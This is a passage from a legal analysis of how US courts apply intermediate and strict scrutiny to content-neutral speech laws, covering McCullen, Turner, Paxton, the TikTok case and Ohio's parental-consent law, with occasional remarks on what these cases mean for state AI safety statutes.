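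One way to reconcile the two decisions is to read *McCullen* as a ruling about proof. The government already had the burden of justifying a content-neutral law, but courts had often let it rely on common sense or on another court having upheld a similar rule. On this reading, the substance of *Ward* is unchanged, but the government now needs evidence that milder measures would not work.

Because *McCullen* requires the government to show why alternatives would fail, the government has to compare its law with those alternatives, as Marshall had asked in his *Ward* dissent. The test differs from strict scrutiny in the word "substantially." Under strict scrutiny, a law can fail because an equally effective measure would burden speech slightly less, whereas under *McCullen* the government has to answer only for alternatives that would burden substantially less speech.

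This partly answers Marshall, since a court may now ask what else would have worked. But Roberts left open how well an alternative has to work. The imaginary city's 9 p.m. ban on amplifiers cut noise complaints from 100 to 10. Suppose the city could have cut them to 20 by fining only the performers who played too loudly. The ban clearly meets *Ward*'s first condition, since complaints would be much higher without it. A court could hold that the fines "fail" to achieve the city's interest because they leave ten more complaints, in which case the city can defend its ban by collecting good data. Otherwise, the court has to decide whether preventing those ten complaints justifies the extra burden on speech, which is the kind of judgment Kennedy wanted to leave to city officials.

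A narrower reading limits *McCullen* to its setting. Streets, sidewalks and parks are traditional public forums, places long open to public speech. Roberts stressed that Massachusetts had taken the "extreme step" of closing part of one to all speakers, and he stressed the special value of leafleting and conversation. If his demand for evidence depends on those facts, it may not apply to a law about websites, laboratories or software, so an AI developer would much prefer one of the broader readings.

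### Panhandlers on the median

The first of the appeals court decisions came from Virginia. Robert Reynolds, who was homeless, supported himself by asking drivers in Henrico County for money. The county had a rule against soliciting drivers while standing in a road or on the median, so people sat down. In 2012 the county banned soliciting, leafleting and selling to drivers from the roadway or median, whether or not the person was standing. People could still hold campaign signs on a median, but Reynolds couldn't hold a sign there asking for help.

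In *Reynolds v. Middleton*, the county's police chief, who had over 40 years' experience, testified that soliciting in the road was dangerous, though he gave no example of an accident. The county also had records of 97 calls to the police about panhandling in 2011 and 93 in the first eight months of 2012. Chief Judge Traxler (2015) thought this evidence, together with some common sense, was enough to show that the practice is dangerous and that the ban would make the road safer.

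He was stricter about whether the ban burdened too much speech, holding that *McCullen* required "actual evidence" on that question and that argument could not replace it. The county's evidence showed at most a problem at busy intersections in its west end, but the ban covered quiet roads and wide medians throughout the county. The county also had no evidence that it had ever prosecuted solicitors who obstructed traffic, or considered a ban limited to dangerous places.

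Traxler sent the case back instead of striking the ban down, so that the county could gather more evidence, because the trial court had ruled before *McCullen*. That supports the view that *McCullen* changed what a government has to prove. In 1991, proof of danger was enough for the Eighth Circuit to uphold a similar ban on soliciting drivers. Henrico County had also shown danger, but after *McCullen* it needed to show more. The comparison isn't exact, since the earlier ban did not cover medians.

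Portland, Maine, went further than Henrico County. In 2013 it banned almost everyone from standing, sitting or staying on any median, except while crossing the street. The city enforced the ban against only five people, all of them panhandlers, but the ban applied equally to political protesters. In *Cutting v. City of Portland* (2015), Judge Barron held for the First Circuit that the ban was invalid on its face.

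The record was bad for the city. Its police chief had warned the council about medians eight inches wide, then admitted at trial that the figure was a guess and that most medians were probably wider. The ban covered a grassy strip up to 50 feet wide and a square with a park bench. Most of the incidents residents reported happened at a handful of intersections, and the chief could recall no safety problem with people holding political signs. The city found three reports of cars running onto medians over four years, none involving a pedestrian. The only person a driver had hit on a median since 2008 was a cyclist using it to cross the road, which the ban allowed.

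Portland argued that its existing laws on obstruction and disorderly conduct were too reactive, partly because police had to give a warning before they could enforce some of them. Barron suggested that the city could have removed the warning requirement. It could also have limited the ban to the dangerous medians, nighttime or bad weather. A city councilor conceded at trial that the council had not fully considered several of these options.

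Both decisions fit *McCullen* closely, but the courts might have reached the same results without it. The two bans burdened a great deal of speech that endangered nobody, and Kennedy had already said in *Ward* that such a rule can fail. A better test of *McCullen*'s effect would be a rule that mostly restricts harmful speech, adopted by a government that never tried anything milder.

### Fifteen feet in Pittsburgh

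Pittsburgh's rule came closer to that. Since 2005 the city had barred people from congregating, patrolling, picketing or demonstrating within 15 feet of the entrance to a health care facility. It had marked zones at only two places, both abortion providers. The Third Circuit had found the 15-foot zone acceptable in 2009, largely because the Supreme Court had upheld similar ones. After *McCullen*, sidewalk counselors sued again, and the trial judge dismissed their free speech claim before the two sides gathered evidence.

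Judge Jordan (2016) revived the claim in *Bruni v. City of Pittsburgh*. He held that the city had to show either that it had tried substantially less restrictive measures and they had failed, or that it had examined them closely and ruled them out for good reason. He said the city didn't have to consider every milder measure, and he exempted laws that burden speech only slightly. But a court could no longer approve a zone just because it resembled one the Supreme Court had upheld.

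Judge Julio Fuentes agreed that the case should continue but thought the majority had invented a rule. He read *McCullen* as an ordinary application of *Ward* to an extreme law. The question had always been whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary, he said, and alternatives matter only as evidence on that question. He warned that Jordan's rule would have courts review how legislatures work instead of what a law does, and that a reasonable law could fall because the city had kept poor records of how it chose it.

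Fuentes was right that a law's effects and its paperwork are different things. Roberts's main sentence on the point is about effects, specifically whether other measures would fail. But Roberts also wrote that Massachusetts had not shown that it "seriously undertook" to solve the problem with milder measures, or that it had considered what worked elsewhere. Those remarks are about what the state did before it passed the law, and Jordan could fairly say that he was taking them at face value. He also made the practical point that intermediate scrutiny would not protect much if a city could ban speech without ever explaining why it passed over much milder options.

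The two judges disagreed about the size of the burden as well. Fuentes calculated that the Massachusetts zones covered more than five times the area of Pittsburgh's. Assuming that people can talk normally eight feet apart, he estimated that a woman would be out of a counselor's conversational range for only three or four steps. Jordan replied that this was speculation at a stage when the court had to accept the counselors' account. He added that the 36-foot zone in Florida had survived while the smaller one in Massachusetts had not.

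Jordan and Fuentes both overstated the support for the tailoring analysis, which Scalia, Kennedy and Justice Clarence Thomas had declined to address. Jordan quoted it as the "unanimous language" of the Supreme Court, and Fuentes wrote that the justices had agreed unanimously that the Massachusetts law failed narrow tailoring.

When the case returned, the evidence was better for the city. In the 1990s Pittsburgh had assigned up to ten officers and a sergeant to keep order outside the clinic. It ended a smaller version of that detail after running into financial trouble in late 2003, and the clinic then reported more shoving and more blocked entrances. A police commander told the city council in 2005 that officers had gone to the clinic 22 times in six months. They had made no arrests. He explained that existing laws dealt with people who blocked the doorway but not with people who stopped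 patients before they reached it. This was something like the record Massachusetts lacked, although a court could still have asked why the police had not arrested anyone for shoving.

In the Third Circuit's *Bruni v. City of Pittsburgh* (2019), Judge Cheryl Krause held that quiet one-on-one counseling was not "demonstrating" or any of the other things the rule forbade. The counselors could therefore keep talking to women inside the zone. Because the rule did not significantly burden speech, the court didn't have to decide whether the record was good enough. The city won, even though it had argued throughout that its rule did cover counseling. In their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2020), the counselors argued that the court had rewritten the law and rejected *McCullen*'s standard, in conflict with three other appeals courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

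Scalia had predicted in *McCullen* that, with a few changes, laws of this kind would be sure to pass Roberts's test. Pittsburgh's zone was smaller, applied in one city and, after Krause's ruling, did not restrict the most valued speech. The result also suggests that a government's duty to produce evidence about alternatives depends on how heavily its law burdens speech. The trial judge had said that because the burden was minimal, the city did not have to show that it had tried or considered any alternatives.

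Even so, the burden of proof stays with the government. In *Colleen Reilly v. City of Harrisburg*, a case about another city's clinic zones, the Third Circuit said it had earlier reversed a trial judge for making the challengers show that the law was not narrowly tailored.

### Away from the sidewalk

Three years later, the Supreme Court applied *McCullen* to a law restricting internet use in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017). North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that allow children to have accounts. The state convicted Lester Packingham, who was on the register because of a 2002 conviction, for a 2010 Facebook post celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket. All eight justices who took part ruled for him.

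Kennedy, who had also written *Ward*, wrote the main opinion. He assumed that the law was content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and cited *McCullen* in holding that the state had not met its burden. He wrote that North Carolina could probably forbid sex offenders from contacting a minor online or using a website to gather information about one. Specific laws like these, he said, had to be the state's "first resort," which comes close to requiring the state to try milder measures first.

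*Packingham* shows that *McCullen* applies beyond physical places, but it is weaker evidence that *McCullen* applies everywhere, because Kennedy compared social media to streets and parks and called it one of the most important places for people to exchange views. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Roberts and Thomas, objected to that comparison. On his reasoning, *Ward*'s second condition was enough to strike down the law, which was so broad that it covered sites such as Amazon and WebMD, where a sex offender is unlikely to find a child to abuse.

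In *Billups v. City of Charleston* (2020), the Fourth Circuit applied *McCullen* to a licensing rule. Charleston, South Carolina, required people to pass a written exam before leading paid tours of the city. The court struck down the requirement, partly because the city had not shown that it had seriously tried or considered milder ways to protect tourists from bad guides. The rule didn't close any place to speech, but tour guides do much of their talking on sidewalks, so the case doesn't settle whether *McCullen* applies when no public forum is involved.

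*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 case about age checks on sexual websites, suggests instead that *McCullen* does not apply in full to every law under intermediate scrutiny. If it did, Texas should have had to show that filtering software would fail to protect children, but the Court upheld the age checks without requiring that. The two cases can be reconciled if an age check burdens adults' speech only modestly, so that filters would not burden *substantially* less of it. That explanation agrees with the Third Circuit's treatment of slight burdens, but it gives judges a lot of discretion, because there is no formula for when a burden becomes substantial.

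The cases fit a sliding scale better than any of the simpler readings. The more a law keeps people from speaking in ways that matter to them, the more evidence the government needs that much milder measures would fail. Closing a sidewalk is clearly a heavy burden, and *Packingham* suggests there are others. If releasing an AI model counts as speech at all, a ban on releasing one would need far more evidence than a short deadline for reporting incidents.

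Fuentes asked how much weight courts should give to a legislature's predictions about a new problem when it has no experience of enforcement, a question that matters more for AI than for clinics. Jordan did not answer directly, but his second option, examining an alternative closely and ruling it out for good reason, does not require a government to wait for a disaster. Illinois could use it to defend its annual audits. A developer would point out that California relies on published frameworks and incident reports without audits, and Illinois would have to explain why it thought that was not enough. Its case would be stronger if legislators had put their reasons on record before they voted.

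## How the test works for broadcasting and internet laws

In the Pittsburgh case, Judge Fuentes asked how far courts should trust a legislature's predictions. A dispute over cable television that reached the Supreme Court twice gives a partial answer. The Court let Congress act on a prediction as long as substantial evidence supported it. In 2025, it took the same approach to a law about TikTok.

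### Cable channels and a forecast by Congress

In 1992 Congress required cable television systems to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations. Cable operators competed with local stations for viewers and advertising. Congress feared that operators would drop many of them, that these stations would then fail, and that households without cable would have less to watch. Much of this was prediction. Several cable companies sued, arguing that the "must-carry" rules interfered with their choice of what to show.

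A trial court upheld the rules in 1993. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the rules were content-neutral and repeated that such rules need not be the least restrictive means, but it sent the case back for more facts. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices on this point, thought the government had not yet shown that local broadcasting was in real danger. He also noted that the trial court had made no findings on whether less restrictive measures were available and would work.

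That remark is surprising because Kennedy had criticized the Second Circuit in *Ward* for searching through alternatives. The two opinions are consistent if alternatives are only evidence of whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary. Fuentes later read *McCullen* this way.

Kennedy also wrote that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions because legislators often have to act before complete evidence exists. Judges must still check that Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

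The trial court then gathered more evidence, and its judges disagreed about it. The majority found that Congress had substantial evidence that the rules were necessary to protect local broadcasters, according to *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC (1997)*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE. The University of Oregon's course page *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* adds that the court found the effect on cable operators minimal and shrinking as cable systems gained capacity.

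In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), a narrow Supreme Court majority upheld the must-carry rules. The majority asked only whether Congress could reasonably have thought that stations would fail without the rules, not whether the justices agreed. Justice Kennedy added that a court should not reject Congress's solution just because another one would be marginally less intrusive.

The majority considered the evidence from the trial court as well as the evidence Congress had when it voted, so a government can strengthen its case after a law passes. Illinois, for example, could give a court new evidence about why AI developers need independent audits, even if its legislators had not discussed that evidence.

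Justice O'Connor dissented in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*. She objected that the majority had ignored one of the government's defenses of must-carry, that it preserved diverse, high-quality local programming. She thought this defense supported her earlier view that the Court was using the wrong framework. She also argued that the majority had misapplied intermediate scrutiny.

The *Turner* cases most help a government that has to prove a danger is real before much harm has occurred. They help less when the government has ignored an obvious milder measure, as Massachusetts had in *McCullen*. The state lost even though everyone accepted that its clinics had a problem. It also had years of experience with clinic protests, so it had less need to rely on predictions.

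### Filtering software in two cases about age checks

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court reviewed the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes. A publisher who checked visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card, had a defense. A trial judge blocked the law soon after Congress passed it.

Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. The government therefore had to show that other measures would protect children less effectively, and it had not ruled out filtering software that parents could install. The Supreme Court left the trial judge's order in place, but its decision was provisional. The evidence was more than five years old, and the two sides still disagreed about important facts. The Court found only that the government had not shown that filters worked worse than the law.

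The Texas law that the Supreme Court reviewed in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) covers similar material. Visitors must prove their age with government identification or transaction records, such as those for a job or mortgage. A website that doesn't check can owe up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get access as a result. At least 21 other states have similar laws.

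Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, chose intermediate scrutiny in four steps:

1. States may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, even if adults have a right to see it.
2. The power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age.
3. Adults therefore have a right to see the material, but no right to see it without proving their age.
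4. Any burden on adults is a side effect of regulating something the First Amendment doesn't protect, as in the draft card case, *O'Brien*.

Thomas also worried that strict scrutiny would cast doubt on rules in most states that require shops to check ages before selling sexual material. The challengers knew of no lawsuit over those rules. He didn't want to make strict scrutiny easier to satisfy, because he believed it protects speech only if laws almost never survive it. By his count, the Court had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it, and that law banned material support for foreign terrorist organizations.

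He distinguished *Ashcroft* on the ground that the federal law banned speech, while the Texas law only burdens it. Under the federal law, prosecutors could charge a publisher who had checked every visitor's age, and the publisher would have to raise the checks as a defense. In Texas, the state has to prove that a website failed to check.

The challengers' alternatives hardly mattered once Thomas had chosen intermediate scrutiny. Besides filters, they proposed that Texas require internet providers to block adult sites unless a household asked for access. Thomas upheld the law whether or not these measures would work better, because Texas would protect children less effectively without it and no substantial part of its burden on speech failed to serve that purpose.

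The challengers also said that the law ruled out face scans, which they thought would threaten privacy less. Thomas saw no need to decide whether the law ruled them out, because Texas didn't have to choose the least restrictive kind of age check.

### Kagan's objections

Justice Kagan, joined by two other justices, thought the Texas law was plainly content-based, because it applies only to websites that show enough sexual material. The Court had applied strict scrutiny in four earlier cases about laws that kept such material from children and made it harder for adults to see. Those cases were *Ashcroft* and three others, about telephone messages, cable channels and an earlier internet law.

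She called Thomas's reasoning circular because he had defined the adults' right to include the age check, then concluded that the age check did not directly burden the right. She also rejected his distinction between bans and burdens. If a government charged people $20 each time they spoke about the Supreme Court, she wrote, judges would apply strict scrutiny just as they would to a ban.

The burden could also be considerable. Visitors may fear that a website will sell the record of what they watched or lose it to hackers. The trial judge found that checks would cost websites at least $40,000 for every 100,000 visitors they verified.

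Kagan's version of strict scrutiny was milder than the one Thomas described. If Texas proved that filters worked less well than age checks, it wouldn't have to use them, and a court would compare its law only with other equally effective measures, such as a more private kind of age check. She thought Texas might be able to prove that filters were less effective. She objected that the majority would let the state reject a measure that protected children better and burdened adults less.

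That is a strong objection to the result, though *Ward* already let governments pass over less restrictive measures when a law is content-neutral. *Paxton*'s use of intermediate scrutiny is more doubtful, because the law applies only to websites with a certain kind of content.

On the evidence available, that choice decided the outcome, since the trial judge had applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because of the same filters. But that order was preliminary, so Texas might have produced better evidence later.

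### TikTok and its four alternatives

The level of review probably mattered less in the dispute over TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users. In 2024 Congress banned distributing or maintaining the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The government feared that China would use the company to collect Americans' personal data and to secretly manipulate what users saw. The Supreme Court relied on the concern about data.

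The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the law in December 2024. Two of the three judges assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the law satisfied it. Chief Judge Srinivasan also voted to uphold the law, but he would have applied intermediate scrutiny. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law.

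TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to get such information. The Court applied Kennedy's rule from *Turner* that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions. There was evidence that China had spent years collecting data on Americans, and Chinese law could force ByteDance to cooperate. The government didn't have to show that China had already used TikTok this way. The justices also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned national security, where information can be hard to obtain. They did not use the government's classified evidence.

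TikTok and its users proposed four alternatives. The Court dismissed them together, but Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, discussed some of them in more detail:

- Congress could have required TikTok to disclose the risks to users. Gorsuch pointed out that the app could read the contact lists of users who allowed it to, so a warning would not protect people on those lists who had never joined TikTok.
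- Congress could have restricted the sharing of data with China. Gorsuch doubted that American penalties would deter Chinese agents. TikTok's software was also so large and complex that officials might not detect violations.
- The government could have accepted a security agreement that ByteDance had proposed. Executive branch officials had negotiated with the company in 2021 and 2022, and concluded that its proposal did not reduce the risks enough.
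- The government could have used the law's general procedure for apps that a foreign adversary controls. It requires public notice and a finding by the president that the app is a significant threat. Neither the Court nor Gorsuch explained separately why this would not have been enough.

The Court's main answer, based on *Turner* and *Ward*, was that the government has "latitude" in designing content-neutral rules. The justices also noted that the law did not ban TikTok outright, since the app could continue under a new owner. But TikTok said it could not complete a sale in the 270 days the law allowed, and the government did not dispute that.

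The Court distinguished *McCullen* in one sentence: "Nor did the Government ignore less restrictive approaches already proven effective." It described *McCullen* as a case in which the state had not considered milder measures that other places had used successfully. If lower courts follow that description, a government has to address alternatives with a record of success, but perhaps not every plausible alternative. This would help legislators who write AI safety laws, because few methods of preventing AI catastrophes have much of a record.

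Relying heavily on that sentence would be risky, however. The government had spent years negotiating with TikTok before Congress acted, so the Court didn't have to decide how the test applies when a government has explored no alternatives. The justices also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their ruling. They had heard the case only a week earlier, the technology was new, and TikTok combined an enormous amount of data with exposure to a foreign adversary. They wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry. Even so, Thomas cited *TikTok* for the ordinary tailoring test in *Paxton* five months later, without mentioning this warning.

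The D.C. Circuit's decision and Gorsuch's opinion both suggest that the TikTok law would have survived either test. Gorsuch seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he thought it served a compelling interest and was appropriately tailored whatever the level of review. The other justices never applied strict scrutiny, so it is not certain that the law would have survived it.

The level of scrutiny probably mattered less partly because the government had investigated the alternatives and could explain why they would fail. National security probably mattered too. In the terrorism case that Thomas counted as the only one in which a law satisfied strict scrutiny, the Court had deferred to the executive branch's assessment of the facts. The federal government could ask for similar deference when defending an AI law aimed at the theft of model weights by foreign spies. A state defending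 a law about the same danger would have a weaker claim to deference, since states don't conduct foreign policy or run intelligence agencies that could assess the threat.

### What lower courts have done since Paxton

*Paxton* has not settled which level of review applies to laws about children and social media. Minors have a right to see most of the speech on those platforms, so states can't simply repeat Thomas's argument about material that is obscene for minors. Thomas agreed in a footnote that laws burdening fully protected speech get the same level of review as laws banning it.

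Courts have disagreed about these laws. The Eleventh Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a Florida law in November 2025, over a dissent that favored strict scrutiny. Federal trial judges applied strict scrutiny to a Louisiana law in December 2025 and a Virginia law in February 2026. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

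In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (June 2026), the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld Ohio's version, which requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before someone under 16 can open an account. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, had persuaded a trial judge to strike the law down two months before *Paxton*. Two of the three appeals judges voted to reverse that decision, but they gave different reasons.

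Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny to Ohio's law. Ohio had argued for rational-basis review because the law regulates contracts with children, but Clay rejected this argument, citing *Paxton*, where the Supreme Court had reserved rational-basis review for laws that don't affect fundamental rights at all. He thought the Ohio law was content-based because officials could consider a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether children were likely to use it. The law also exempted sites where users only comment on the news.

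Even so, Clay thought the law survived. NetChoice had proposed that Ohio tell parents more about the tools they already had for supervising their children online. Clay answered that children can get online in many ways, often anonymously, and that parents can't keep up with every new platform. Information about one app's controls doesn't much help a parent who doesn't know the child uses the app. He described the consent requirement as a marginal burden aimed precisely at unsupervised use.

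Ohio's evidence of harm was mixed. The state relied heavily on a 2023 advisory from the U.S. Surgeon General, which reported that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. The advisory cited a study of Facebook's gradual introduction at colleges, which linked its arrival to a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in anxiety among students. But the advisory also said that most research showed only correlations and that the results varied.

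NetChoice compared this evidence with California's in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors. Clay thought Ohio's evidence was stronger because it linked social media to serious conditions such as depression, while California's studies had found very small effects. Citing *Turner*, he added that objections to Ohio's evidence would at most create a factual dispute, which would not entitle NetChoice to win without a trial.

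Judge Ritz dissented. He agreed that strict scrutiny applied, but thought the law clearly failed it. A parent has to consent only once, after which the child can use the site without further supervision. Ritz could not see how this would prevent addiction, poor sleep or bullying. He also stressed that strict scrutiny requires the court to ask whether a less restrictive alternative exists, even if the law is effective.

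Ritz followed Thomas's description of strict scrutiny in *Paxton* more closely, under which laws fail except in truly extraordinary circumstances. Clay's approach was closer to Kagan's, since he took the alternative seriously and explained why it would be less effective. But he required little proof that one-time consent would reduce the harms Ohio had identified. His opinion shows how a judge can apply strict scrutiny in name and still give a state considerable leeway.

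Judge Batchelder cast the deciding vote without choosing a level of review. She doubted that strict scrutiny applied and thought NetChoice had not proved enough to have the whole law struck down. In discussing the evidence of harm, she noted that the Surgeon General had called a lack of data from technology companies an obstacle to research. States could make a similar point about AI developers, who know much more than legislators do about their unreleased models.

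The ruling leaves the Sixth Circuit without a majority opinion on the level of review. Two judges favored strict scrutiny, but one of them dissented. NetChoice had won cases over similar laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia, according to AP's *Court Orders Ohio Restrictions on Kids’ Use of Social Media Restored* (2026). Calvert called the decision an unusual setback for the group and argued that a higher court should overturn it in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026). NetChoice said after the ruling that it was reviewing its options, according to WYSU's *Panel of federal judges upholds Ohio's age verification law on social media* (2026).

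Batchelder's reasoning could matter a lot for AI laws. She relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that anyone challenging a whole law under the First Amendment must work out everything the law covers before weighing its unconstitutional applications against the rest. NetChoice and Ohio had agreed to skip the usual exchange of evidence, and NetChoice told the trial judge that the existing record was enough. Batchelder couldn't tell from that record how much of the law applied to curated feeds, which the companies have a right to arrange, and how much applied to services such as private messaging, where the companies' speech rights may be weaker.

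Ritz thought this was unnecessary because every covered company had the same duty to block children who lacked consent. That reasoning would be harder to apply to California's SB 53, which combines published safety frameworks, confidential reports to the state and protections for whistleblowers. A developer challenging the whole act would have to sort through all of these duties, even though the state has the burden of justifying each restriction on speech. Challenging one duty at a time would usually be safer.

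## How courts decide whether a law is content-neutral

Justices Thomas and Kagan disagreed about the Texas age checks largely because he treated the burden on adults as incidental and she thought the law was plainly content-based. Courts classify a law by working through three questions:

1. Does the law burden speech in a way that the First Amendment covers?
2. Does the text of the law draw lines by topic or message?
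3. If the text is neutral, does the government's reason for the law depend on what people say?

A law that burdens speech is content-based if either its text or its justification depends on the message.

### Does the law burden speech at all?

Some laws, such as a ban on leaflets, regulate speech directly. Others regulate conduct that can carry a message, such as burning a draft card. A law can also make speech harder by regulating something that carries no message. For example, a special tax on newsprint applies to a purchase, but newspapers would pay most of it.

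In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply. Closing the store would stop it from selling books there, but the law was about prostitution and applied to any building used for it. The Court added that the First Amendment can apply to a law about activity with no message if the law puts a "disproportionate burden" on people engaged in protected speech.

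The Supreme Court has never explained how to tell when a burden on speech is disproportionate. The TikTok case raised the problem because the law regulated who could own the app. The company could not name a case in which the Court had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of expression, and the law did not regulate TikTok's users. But because the company could not complete a sale in time, the law would in effect shut down the app, and the justices agreed that this would burden the users' speech.

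They also gave reasons why the First Amendment might still not apply. The law was aimed at a foreign adversary's control of the app, and an order to sell the company was several steps removed from a user losing a place to post videos. They admitted they had no clear framework for such cases and assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have decided whether the First Amendment applied, because she thought earlier cases left no doubt that it did. She reasoned that TikTok expresses itself by choosing and arranging videos, and that the law stopped other companies from distributing the result. The law also limited whom TikTok could work with on its recommendation algorithm, even after a sale.

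A court has to decide whether a law about ownership or equipment burdens speech enough to trigger intermediate scrutiny, unless the law would survive that test anyway. *TikTok* offers little guidance on how large the burden must be.

### Does the text draw lines by message?

The town of Gilbert, Arizona, sorted signs into 23 categories and set different size, location and timing rules for each. It gave the most freedom to "ideological" signs and less to "political" signs, those designed to influence an election. It was strictest about temporary signs directing people to events held by churches, charities and other nonprofit groups. Clyde Reed, who helped oversee the Good News Community Church, challenged the rules, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*.

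The Ninth Circuit thought the Town of Gilbert's rules were content-neutral because the town had no hostility toward any message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed and held that a law whose text is content-based gets strict scrutiny whatever the motive behind it, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported. A law can be content-based even if it treats every opinion on a topic equally. The Court's example was a ban on using sound trucks for political speech, which would be content-based even if it applied to all parties.

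After *Reed*, courts treat a law as content-based if its text is content-based, even if the government had a good motive. They can also treat a neutrally worded law as content-based if the government had a bad motive.

All nine justices voted against the town in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), but only five others joined Justice Thomas's opinion, according to Willamette Law Online's case summary. Justices Kagan, Ginsburg and Breyer agreed with the result but not with his reasoning.

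Thomas had also written that some laws distinguish between messages more subtly, by defining speech by its "function or purpose." That phrase could cover many ordinary laws, including any rule about advertising or asking for money. The Court limited it seven years later in *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022).

Austin allowed digital signs for things on the same site as the sign, but not for things elsewhere. A diner could put up a digital sign outside its own door, but a billboard company could not digitize a billboard a mile away that advertised the diner. Reagan, a company that owned billboards in the city, applied in 2017 to digitize some of them, and the city refused. The Fifth Circuit held that the rule was content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which kind it was, so it applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the city.

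Justice Sotomayor, writing for five justices, rejected that approach. A law can be content-neutral even if an official must read a sign to apply it, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the sign's topic. Austin's officials needed to know only where the advertised diner was.

She compared the rule to limits on solicitation. The Minnesota State Fair had allowed requests for money only at assigned locations. Members of a Krishna group could walk around the fairgrounds discussing their beliefs, but they could not ask for donations as they went. An official had to listen to tell the difference, yet the Court had upheld the fair's rule as content-neutral in 1981 because it treated commercial and charitable requests alike.

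Sotomayor read the phrase "function or purpose" as a warning about laws that use speech's function or purpose as a substitute for its topic. The town of Gilbert defined political signs by their purpose of influencing an election, which is another way of describing their subject. A definition that mentions purpose can still be neutral if it doesn't stand in for a topic.

Sotomayor also relied on history. About two-thirds of the states distinguish between signs in a similar way, and the city said that tens of thousands of local governments do too. A legislature that regulates a new technology has no such tradition to cite, although Sotomayor's main argument about the text doesn't depend on one. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, dissented and accused the majority of undoing *Reed*.

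*City of Austin* also changed how courts can use *McCullen*, where Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the clinic law would be content-based if officials had to "examine the content of the message" to decide whether someone had broken it. After *City of Austin*, a law is not content-based merely because officials must examine a message to find out where a diner is, but it is still content-based if they must examine the message to find out what it argues.

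### Breyer's objection

Justice Breyer joined the majority in *City of Austin* because *Reed* was binding, but he thought *Reed* was wrong. He listed ordinary laws that depend on what people say, including rules about securities disclosures, drug labels, workplace safety warnings and medical records. If courts applied strict scrutiny to all of them, he expected judges to strike down reasonable laws, weaken strict scrutiny to save those laws, or invent so many exceptions that the rules became unworkable.

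Breyer would have treated content discrimination as a rule of thumb. He wanted courts to ask whether a law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its goals, and whether there were less restrictive ways to reach them. Courts would weigh such an alternative as one factor, so it would not automatically defeat a content-based law, and it could still count against a neutral one.

Breyer's prediction about exceptions was at least partly right, since *City of Austin* itself depends on a fine distinction between reading a sign for its topic and reading it for its location. But his alternative would require judges to weigh harms and goals case by case, which would make it harder for speakers to know in advance what the government may forbid.

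### Does the reason for the law depend on the message?

Under *Ward*, a law with neutral text is still content-based if the government can't justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or adopted it because of disagreement with the message.

The challengers in *McCullen* argued that Massachusetts had a hidden purpose because it set up its zones only at abortion clinics, so nearly all the speech the law restricted was about abortion. The Supreme Court thought this was not enough. Whether people broke the law depended on where they were, and even someone standing silently in a zone could break it. A neutral law doesn't become content-based just because it affects some topics more than others. Massachusetts's stated goals were to protect public safety and to keep sidewalks and clinic entrances clear, and Roberts thought neither goal depended on anyone's opinion.

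The challengers replied that crowds can block any building, so a state that cared only about access would not have singled out abortion clinics. Roberts answered that the state had a record of crowding, obstruction and violence at these clinics and apparently no similar problem elsewhere. He wrote that a legislature may address a problem where it occurs and should be encouraged to choose the option that restricts less speech.

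Justice Scalia objected that only one clinic was known to have these problems. Roberts accepted that the fit was poor but treated this as a defect in tailoring. Scalia's objection shows the difficulty for legislators, who may burden too much harmless speech with a broad law but can be accused of attacking one kind of speech if they narrow it. Good evidence of where the problem occurs helps them justify a narrow law and avoid an overly broad one.

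The law also let clinic employees enter the zones while doing their jobs. The challengers thought this favored one side of the abortion debate, since the Boston clinic used escorts who walked patients to the door. Roberts replied that the clinics needed some such exemption. It covered workers shoveling snow and guards at the entrance as well as escorts, and there was no evidence that any clinic had authorized its staff to talk about abortion in the zones. If a clinic had, the exemption would have favored one side, and the challengers could have contested the zone at that clinic.

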